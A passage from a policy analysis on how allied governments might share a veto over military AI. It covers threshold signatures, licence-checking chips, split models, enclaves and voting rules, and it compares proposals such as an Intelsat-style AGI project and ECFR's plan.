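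The same line can show how. In this example, the request is the number 4 and the signature is the request times the secret, 4 × 7 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. A multiplies the request by its own share and sends 4 × 10 = 40, or 7. C does the same and sends 4 × 5 = 20, or 9. These two results lie on a new line, which rises by 1 at each step and therefore starts at 6, the correct signature. Neither government revealed its share, and nobody calculated the secret. In this toy version an outsider could still work out the secret by dividing 6 by 4 modulo 11, so real schemes use operations that are far too hard to reverse. A new request is a different number and needs new contributions from two governments.

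Alternatively, each government can sign with its own key, and the processor counts the valid signatures. This *multisignature* also records who agreed, which a threshold signature does not necessarily do. Allies might want to keep or avoid such a record because they could later argue about responsibility for a strike.

However, a signature requirement works only if a device in the data centre checks the signature and keeps the model from running without it.

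### Processors that need a licence

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting that check next to the AI processor, in a sealed enclosure that holds both the AI processor and a smaller "guarantee processor". Everything that goes in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can block work that breaks the rules loaded into it. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of its secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI processor. Either the owner alone or a group of states together could set the rules.

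In the strictest version, governments would approve each job separately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this workload approval, rates its feasibility as medium and estimates that it is two to five years away. A looser version uses a licence that covers a period or an amount of computing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how such a licence could work:

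1. The processor generates a random number that it has never used before, and its operator sends the number to the governments.
2. If enough of them agree, they sign a licence for that number. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the next number will be different.
3. The operator passes the licence to the processor, where circuits check the signature against public keys built into the chip.
4. If the signature is valid, the circuits add to a usage allowance, and each computation reduces the allowance by one.
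5. When the allowance reaches zero, circuits that the processor cannot work without shut off until a new licence arrives.

Petrie would scatter thousands of these checks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each check needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and ten thousand checks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, a widely used AI processor from the American company Nvidia.

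This design exists only on paper, and the closest existing hardware does less. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has the manufacturer's keys fused into it and checks that its basic software is genuine before it starts. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Ansari says licensing that could withstand a hostile state still needs research and development.

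Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention one prototype of a guarantee processor, which measures power consumption. They suggest that developers could tolerate 1 to 2 per cent in extra costs, or 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, but these figures are targets, not measurements. They estimate that the new chips would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on them. An alliance equipping one data centre would not need to replace the world's stock of chips. It might add a guarantee processor to existing machines by swapping their network cards, though it would still need the manufacturer's cooperation for the more secure versions.

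Sharing control among governments is the least developed part. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list multiparty control among possible ways to prevent risky training runs, though they disagree about which items on the list are desirable. In Ansari's summary, training would start only after all the required parties had signed. He rates the idea speculative, the lowest of his four grades, because no prototype exists and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one party didn't answer.

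Training also suits this kind of approval better than wartime use does. A large training run lasts for weeks, so its owners lose little by waiting two days for signatures. Staff query a targeting system all day, so governments would have to license a whole period of use in advance, which is another form of pre-delegation.

### Splitting the model itself

Another way to enforce joint control is to give each state a part of the model. A neural network processes data in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, proposed distributing the layers so that no party can run the model alone. With two states, it would work as follows:

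1. State A holds the first layer. It runs the input, such as a satellite image, through that layer and obtains a list of numbers called activations.
2. A sends the activations to state B.
3. B runs them through the remaining layers and obtains the answer.

If two states each hold part of a model and either stops taking part, neither gets an answer. The calculations are the same as in an ordinary model, so the split mainly adds the time it takes to send activations between the states. Three states could require the consent of any two by dividing the model into three parts and each holding a different two. Any two states would then have all three parts between them.

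The weakness is that B could train a replacement for the layer it lacks. To measure how much work this would take, Martic and colleagues trained a model, reset one of its layers to random values, and retrained it until it performed as well as before. They divided the amount of retraining by the amount of original training. A result near 0 means that the missing layer gives almost no protection, and 1 means that B would need as much training as if it started from scratch.

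For two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, full recovery took about 40 per cent of the original training. Partial recovery often took much less. The number of missing weights made little difference. Models that learn by playing video games were harder to restore, because a model with missing weights plays too badly to generate the experience it needs for training. One of these models recovered much more easily when the researchers gave it the original model's stored experience.

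The 40 per cent is an upper limit on the protection, since a better method might need less. If B originally trained the model in 30 days, it could recover the model in at most about 12 on the same machines, and could do so secretly before any crisis. B could also learn from the activations it received from A's layer over a year of joint use. Martic and colleagues mention this attack but did not test it, and their networks were far smaller than today's language models. A split model therefore gives A a veto that might last for days or weeks, and A could not be sure that B had not already removed it.

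Splitting a model can also reveal what the partners ask it. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a language model whose first two layers stayed on the user's machine. A simple attack on the activations recovered about 59 per cent of the tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process. The test set had only 221 examples, and a better attacker could probably recover more. State A might object to State B reading its questions, but a state asked to keep its half running during a crisis would at least have some idea of what it was helping to do.

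Two forms of encryption remove both weaknesses, but they are very slow. In *secure multiparty computation*, every weight is split into shares, as in the example with the line, and the parties calculate on the shares without combining them. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first test on a model with 7 billion weights, run with three parties, took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes almost 17 hours. The test also assumed that all the parties would follow the procedure honestly.

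In homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted numbers without being able to read them. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) estimates that running a full language model this way is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal, so an answer that now takes one second would take about 3 to 28 hours.

Adding governments makes joint calculation slower still. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that even small neural networks took less than a second with two parties but several seconds with five, not counting network delay. Researchers are trying to make it faster, and *FuseFSS* (2026) tested a newer method on two servers with one graphics processor each. For now, allies might be able to run a small image classifier this way if they can wait for the results, but not the chat model that a headquarters uses all day.

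### Releasing the weights into a sealed enclave

A *protected enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a section of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Allies could combine one with a shared key:

1. State B encrypts the model's weights and deletes every unencrypted copy. Each government receives a share of the key.
2. State A, the host, starts an enclave in its data centre. The processor issues a signed report that identifies the software running inside.
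3. Each government compares the report with the software it has agreed to. If it consents to the use, it sends its share, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
4. When enough shares have arrived, the enclave's software assembles the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. When the permission expires, the software erases the key and the weights.

Assembling the key matters less here because it happens where no government can see the key. The model also runs at close to its normal speed, unlike one under homomorphic encryption. Most of the parts can be bought, but no published test appears to have combined them for several governments.

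Nvidia sells enclaves on the H100. According to Petrie and Aarne, an early version in April 2025 worked on a single server and was not claimed to resist sophisticated physical tampering. A single server is too small to train an advanced model but may be enough to run a targeting model. Enclaves also have a poor security record. Researchers repeatedly found flaws in Intel's SGX, an older type, according to Ansari, who describes its history as cautionary.

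Better protection against tampering exists for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four encryption modules on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under an American government standard. Nobody is publicly known to have broken into these models, although someone broke into an older IBM one. A similar enclosure for AI processors would have to let out far more heat without giving an attacker a way in.

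Enclaves can also guarantee a state's access to a model instead of giving other states a veto over its use. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one state could give another a model that the recipient can run privately and permanently but cannot copy or alter. The supplier would give up any right to withdraw it. Ukraine, which lost satellite services in the middle of a war, would presumably prefer that arrangement to one in which five governments have to renew their consent every week. The partners would have to choose between guaranteed access and a veto before they set up the equipment.

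### How many governments should have to approve?

A threshold scheme can require unanimity, a simple majority or anything in between. The choice affects the risk of blocking a justified use and the risk of allowing an unjustified one. Suppose each of five governments approves a justified request in time with probability 0.9 and wrongly approves an unjustified one with probability 0.1, and assume for now that they decide independently. All five then approve a justified request with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If four approvals are enough, the probability rises to 92 per cent, because the rule also accepts the five cases in which exactly one government fails to approve (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1).

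| Approvals needed | Justified requests approved | Unjustified requests approved | Governments that can fail to answer without blocking | Keys an enemy must steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 0 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% | 1 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.86% | 2 | 3 |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41% | 4 | 1 |

Unanimity becomes much harder as the group grows. With 32 governments, the number in NATO, all would approve a justified request only 3 per cent of the time. Each government would have to approve 99.7 per cent of justified requests for all 32 to agree nine times out of ten.

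On these figures, if 90 of 100 requests are justified and 10 are not, unanimity blocks about 36 more justified requests than a 3-of-5 rule and prevents, on average, less than a tenth of one additional unjustified use. Unanimity is therefore worth having only if a single wrongful use does at least as much harm as missing about 420 justified ones. That could be true of nuclear weapons but is unlikely to be true of a system that warns of incoming missiles.

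It is unrealistic to assume that the governments err independently, though, because allies read the same intelligence, talk to one another and often follow the strongest member. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one false report misleads all five at once, and each government's overall error rate stays at 10 per cent, unanimity lets through 5.0 per cent of unjustified requests and a 3-of-5 rule lets through 5.1 per cent. Unanimity has then lost almost all the protection it seemed to offer. A second source of intelligence would help more than requiring a fourth or fifth government to consent.

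Shared opinions make unanimous approval of justified requests more likely. If the five governments nearly always agree, they all approve such a request in close to 90 per cent of cases instead of 59. But a network failure could cut off three or more of them at once, and then even a 3-of-5 rule would fail.

This arithmetic treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake. In the example of the disputed coast, state C objects to the strikes because it does not want that war, and better information might not change its mind. A 2-of-3 rule would let A and B outvote it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules, since other states could otherwise combine against them.

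The rules for starting a system can also differ from the rules for stopping it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that some systems should shut down only if all the overseers agree, while others should shut down if any one overseer orders it. They warn that if individual partners order shutdowns too often, the system will not be worth sharing.

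A licence that expires makes stopping easier, because the system shuts down unless enough governments act to keep it going. A NATO operation, by contrast, continues until members reach a new consensus to end it. But if renewal required unanimity, one government could demand concessions every time the licence ran out. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every approver's signature for new rules but only a majority's to extend the old ones. If five allies approved the system for a war and two later turned against it, the other three could keep extending the licence.

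### The host and the spare copy

State A can always stop a model in its own data centre by cutting the power. The locks have to prevent A from running the model without its partners' consent. A well-equipped host could try to get past them by disturbing the voltage just as a chip checks a signature, or by cutting into the circuits with an ion beam. Petrie designed his off-switch mainly to resist a secret private project with a budget of around a billion dollars, and he treats a state that holds the chips as a more ambitious case.

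Inspectors might miss a small amount of tampering during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 100 were compromised, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. These checks are meant to detect cheating on the scale needed to train an advanced model, but an ally that wanted to steal a trained model might need to compromise only one device.

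The partners must also trust whoever designed the lock. Only the United States could open the coded locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe, and Europeans might fear that an American AI processor contained a backdoor. For rival blocs, Aarne and Petrie propose using two guarantee processors, one from each side, and having the device shut down if their outputs differ. In their illustration, this raises the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent. Allies could also use two processors, but they would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted.

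None of this helps if someone has a usable copy of the weights elsewhere. In step 1 of the enclave procedure, B is supposed to delete every unencrypted copy, but no partner can prove that it has. Deleting copies would not help with models whose weights are published, such as Llama and Mistral Small, which NATO's Maven uses, because anyone with suitable processors can run them. Allies could lock the data or the software around such a model, but not the model itself.

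A hardware lock has a similar gap. Aarne and Petrie ask, but don't answer, how anyone could stop a state at war from replacing the locked chip in a drone with an unrestricted one. Changing the processors in a data centre would presumably be easier than rebuilding a drone.

### Lost and stolen keys

War makes it more likely that a government holding a key will be unreachable when the others need its consent. If every government must consent, an enemy can shut down the system for everyone by cutting one capital's communications. If any three of five keys are enough, the system still works after the loss of two governments, but an enemy that captured three keys could issue licences itself.

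To cope with a cut network, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and a backup, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows licences on physical media. But a long licence weakens the veto. If the governments sign a seven-day licence on Monday and one turns against the war on Tuesday, the system runs for six more days whatever that government does.

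Another problem with Petrie's design is that the usage allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. If a missile knocked out the electricity at A's data centre for ten minutes, every chip there would need a new licence before it could work again, possibly while communications were also down. Engineers could store the allowance in memory that survives a power cut, but they would then have to prevent the host from resetting it.

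Stolen keys are easier to deal with if the allies notice the theft. In a threshold scheme, the shareholders can draw a new line through the same secret and hand out new points on it as shares. The public key in the chips stays the same, and the thief's old share does not work with the new ones. Members could use the same method to remove a government that left the alliance, as long as enough of the others destroyed their old shares. If each government had its own key built permanently into the chips, the members would have to replace the hardware instead.

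### A fallback for small models

Designers have an obvious reason not to let every processor stop working when governments fail to agree. Aarne and Petrie discuss a *baseline ruleset*, a restricted mode that a device would enter when its permission expired and that would still allow any computation below a certain size. They compare it to a bill of rights for users, but admit that it would be very hard to build into early versions.

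This is sensible for civilian purposes, since a hospital could keep reading its scans during a diplomatic dispute. But military systems do not always need large models. Software that spots launchers in drone video may run on a processor small enough to fit in the drone, and some versions of Mistral Small run on a single graphics card. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing power will probably not be enough for specialised military AI that uses little of it.

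If the fallback permitted models of this size, B could keep looking for missile batteries after C refused consent. If it did not, C's refusal would also stop the shipping watch. The designers could instead name the programs that may always run, but the allies would then have to agree beforehand which uses of the same software were harmless.

### Approving what nobody can see

Even with a perfect lock, the value of consent depends on what the governments know when they sign. A request might identify the model, the processors and the period of use, but C could not tell from these whether an officer will ask the model to find fishing boats or missile launchers, since the model and the software are the same in both cases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that whoever approves individual workloads may need substantial access to the algorithms, which states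 are often least willing to show.

The chip cannot supply information the governments lack. Aarne and Petrie point out that it would have trouble detecting whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about licences in general. In its design, representatives who share a signing key decide outside the hardware whether a use has done harm, and the chip only enforces the limits in the licence they issue.

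In the case of Britain's permission for the bombers at Fairford, a processor could enforce "these machines, until 30 April", but it would need reliable labels on the targets to enforce "only launchers that have fired at a Gulf state". Britain would therefore still depend on American records for the second condition.

The lock works much better for a change of model. Software can calculate a fingerprint from a model's weights, and altering a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. Governments could test a new version for as long as they liked before signing its fingerprint, and the processors would load only signed versions. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, an ally sharing the system could have used such a lock to keep Claude running until the ally had tested the replacement, though it would still have had no say in what anyone asked either model to do.

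## What voting rules have been proposed for AI owned by several states?

Before a processor can count signatures, governments have to agree whose signatures count and how many are enough. Researchers have suggested several rules for AI that states would own or run together. Most of the proposals are about building very advanced AI, and none contains a rule on who must consent before a member uses it in a war. They are still the closest published attempts to divide power over a shared model.

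In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would train the largest models together. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Intelsat was the organisation through which the United States and its allies jointly owned communications satellites from 1964.

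*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) excludes both the United States and China from membership. The members would be "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to compete alone. Of the four proposals, only *NATO's digital arsenal* is about military software. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published it after NATO's 2026 summit in Ankara.

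| | Belfield | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues | ECFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US, allied democracies and companies | Nine founders including the US; others can buy shares | Bridge powers | NATO allies; without the US if it refuses |
| Data centres | In the US | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | A few core sites, as far as possible in member states | Not specified |
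| Model weights | Held centrally, or licensed to bodies in each country | Encrypted and split among the founders | For the founders to decide | Not specified; all governments see the software's source code |
| Votes | Probably none | In proportion to investment | Not specified | Not specified |
| Veto | The US decides | The US, or any four founders, on major decisions | Not specified | Not specified |
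| Use in a war | No rule | A vote on deploying a model, none on later uses | No rule | Raises the problem, gives no rule |

### Votes in proportion to money

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the satellite organisation weighted members' votes by their expected use of the system. The United States, which made the most international telephone calls, started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, however many countries joined, so it could block any decision and take ordinary ones alone.

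Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. The allies held 39.9 per cent at the start, so they could stop the Americans only if allies with more than two-thirds of those votes refused their support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so if all three sided with Washington, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

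In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. To get a quick deal, the Americans had also agreed to renegotiate the terms later. From 1973 the new terms capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system.

A rule that lowers the number of votes required after a set time could suit a crisis if that time were six hours instead of 60 days. Allies who objected would gain time to argue, and the acting state would know that a small group could not delay it for long. But a state confident of getting the lower number of votes would wait until that number applied.

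Forethought adapts these rules for AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 per cent, the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, and 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

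The two-thirds voting requirement protects the allies less than it seems to. If every share counts towards the total, the United States, with 52 per cent, needs almost 15 percentage points more from other shareholders. But if companies buy the whole 23 per cent and only shares with votes count, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and reaches two-thirds alone. The note does not specify which method applies.

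The founders' test would close this gap, because the United States would still need five other founders. But the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits that test and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so governments that signed it as written could have no veto, even if they voted together. This may be an oversight, since Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

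*Thoughts on AGI and world government* also favours fixed shares of voting power over one vote per country or per person, but it recommends a time limit on the first arrangement, because a project that developed AGI might grow into something like a world government.

### When the votes and the switches disagree

The Intelsat plan for AI bases members' voting power on their investment. Any six of the nine founding countries can together decrypt the model weights. The leaders of all nine have access to kill switches in the data centres, as a safeguard in case the United States seizes the project after it succeeds.

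Suppose the United States wants to use a finished model to plan an air campaign and the other eight founders object. Under the note's rules, deploying a model is a major decision, so the eight could have blocked its release. But the list of major decisions doesn't include a new use of a model already in service. If using the model for the campaign counts as an ordinary decision, the United States can outvote them with its 52 per cent.

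The eight still have the switches. If each leader can use one alone, as Forethought implies but does not state, New Zealand has a practical veto over a project of which it owns perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. That veto would be as blunt as state A's power switch in the example of the disputed coast.

The treaty text also promises countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. A target state might appeal to that promise, but enforcing the treaty is a major decision, and the United States would have enough votes to block enforcement against itself.

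### Consultation instead of votes

Belfield considers three voting rules for his partnership: unanimity, one vote per state, and the International Monetary Fund's method, which gives members extra votes according to their contributions. He expects the US government to reject all three, because each could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would decide and would notify or consult the others. His model is the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that produced the F-35. The United States came first, and the allies that shared the costs joined in three tiers, which affected how much technology they received and how soon they got access.

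The partners could still complain or leave. Leaving would be a serious threat while the project needed their money, engineers and chips, but a weak one during a war, because the American data centres would keep running the model the partners had helped pay for.

Belfield also argues that a joint project would frighten rivals less than an American one, because a president planning a surprise attack would find it hard to persuade allies and companies in secret. This would reassure rivals only if the allies had to agree, or at least learned of the plan in time to object rather than being notified afterwards. A real allied veto would reassure rivals more, but it would make deterrent threats less credible, just as a veto over nuclear weapons would.

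### Guaranteed access without Washington

Abecassis and colleagues don't propose a voting rule. They want managers who can act quickly under the member states' oversight, and they warn against the "lengthy consensus processes" that have slowed other joint projects. They expect the partnership to strengthen its members' armed forces, but they don't discuss what happens when one member wants to fight and another objects.

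They also leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. In a crisis, this choice could matter more than any vote, because the other members can cut off a state that relies on a central service but not one that runs its own copy.

The memo's main aim is to protect members from being cut off by a foreign supplier. Licensed copies serve that aim best and are the memo's working assumption. A partnership built on them would give members independence from Washington but very little control over one another.

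ECFR starts from the same fear, citing the Government Reference Architecture, American software that lets drones from different manufacturers work together. The software is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its integration, updates and distribution. Developers at two European drone companies said they could not see the source code for substantial parts of it. European forces might therefore be unable to check what the software does, or to use it in an operation that Washington opposed.

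Under the proposed remedy, every participating government would see all the source code, and an independent multinational authority would certify, manage and distribute the software. The arrangement would be modelled on Linux, a free operating system that many companies adapt for themselves while a foundation maintains the core. If the United States refused, the EU would build its own system with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine.

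This plan would protect an ally from other states' vetoes but would not give it a veto of its own. A government with the code and the right to adapt it could keep flying its drones without a certificate, though its allies might refuse to connect to them.

The authority would still need a way to decide. Suppose Russia starts jamming Estonian drones and Estonia needs a software fix certified that night. If every government must approve the fix, one that wants to avoid escalation can hold it up. Requiring only a majority, or letting engineers certify fixes by themselves, would prevent this. ECFR does not choose between these rules, although the choice would determine whether the authority could work in wartime.

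### A veto clause on paper

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty whose third article contains a veto that a lawyer could copy for a shared system. Under the treaty, the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Because it would bind rivals and restrict development, the treaty as a whole is not a model for how allies should use AI they share.

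Under one proposal, an Executive Council would make the main decisions, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Both would have to consent to anything new, and if they disagreed, nothing would change. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. The council could delegate more powers to this body, subject to the same veto.

Under the clause, a government that does not answer blocks a new council decision but lets the technical body carry on. Allies could put strike planning under the first rule, and software fixes or the suspension of a hacked account under the second. Estonia would then get its fix unless somebody objected.

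The clause is easier to operate with two members than with nine. Scher and colleagues would let other powerful states join the council but want to limit how many must agree, so that the council can respond quickly.

### Why would the leading state agree?

Aarne and Petrie think major states would probably refuse any rule that could keep them out of advanced AI research indefinitely. They note that one could still welcome a veto for every major state, since AI with global effects would then need broad consent. The United States can build advanced AI without its allies' votes, and its quarrel with Anthropic showed that it can react angrily to limits much weaker than a veto.

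Supporters reply that allies could offer the United States researchers and energy in return, and share costs that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies also have leverage, because the chip industry depends on Dutch machines and on factories in East Asia. Forethought suggests that they could refuse to supply the United States, or offer to supply China. Belfield is more doubtful about a rival allied project, since Japan and South Korea rely on American protection.

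Intelsat is the supporters' best evidence. The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone, but it took on partners before they had put any real pressure on it to do so. It wanted influence in developing countries, and it needed other governments' permission to build ground stations on their territory.

The satellite precedent is weaker evidence for a veto over military AI, because armed forces set up their own satellite systems. An allied vote could lose Washington a contract or delay a launch, but it could not stop a military operation. The threat to withhold chips is also strongest before the data centre is built, because chips the Americans already have will keep working through a crisis. The allies would therefore have to bargain for a veto at the beginning.

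One compromise would be to let states veto only research. Aarne and Petrie suggest separate chips for developing AI and for running it, with the chips that run AI free to operate under basic rules that prevent research. A leading state might accept this more easily, since other states could not veto its use of a working system in an emergency. But an ally worried about a war would have no veto over the decision that mattered to it, which is whether to use the AI in that war.

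A dominant share can also put off the other members. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Allies have more reason than rivals to accept an unequal deal, but if one member held 52 per cent, they would have to trust the government whose power they want to limit.

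### Hosting and leaks

Even under a fair voting rule, the host country would have physical control of the hardware. Belfield would put the data centres in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security, so the United States would control the site as well as the final decision. He considers spreading the data centres across several countries, but expects this to raise costs, weaken security and make monitoring harder. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out in this way.

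Putting half the computers outside the United States, as the Intelsat plan does, would protect the allies less in a war than during training. Running a finished model for one headquarters takes far fewer chips than training it, and the American half would be more than enough. The United States also has many other chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 it had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 processors, almost 14 times the rest of the G7's 79,000. These counts are approximate, but the gap is too large for errors to matter much. The allies' main protection would be the encryption of the weights, which would work only until somebody had a usable copy.

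Even without the United States, some members would have to trust a host country. The bridge powers would have fewer core sites than members, so some would depend on a data centre in, say, France or Germany.

Sharing a model with more governments also gives spies more targets. If each state had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among nine states would be 37 per cent (1 − 0.95⁹). Belfield says this debate is haunted by Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

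Belfield replies that several of the other spies were Americans, and that the United States already trusts its closest allies with very sensitive intelligence. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the Manhattan Project shows that key ideas would leak even from a project that secretive. Keeping allies out would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it.

The calculation also assumes that every member has something worth stealing. A government can vote without holding a copy of the model, and if the founders hold only encrypted parts of the weights, a thief who steals from one founder gets nothing usable. The data centres where the whole model runs are the places to guard. The risk of leaks is therefore a stronger argument against giving every ally a copy than against giving every ally a vote. But an ally with a vote and no copy depends on the host to respect the result.
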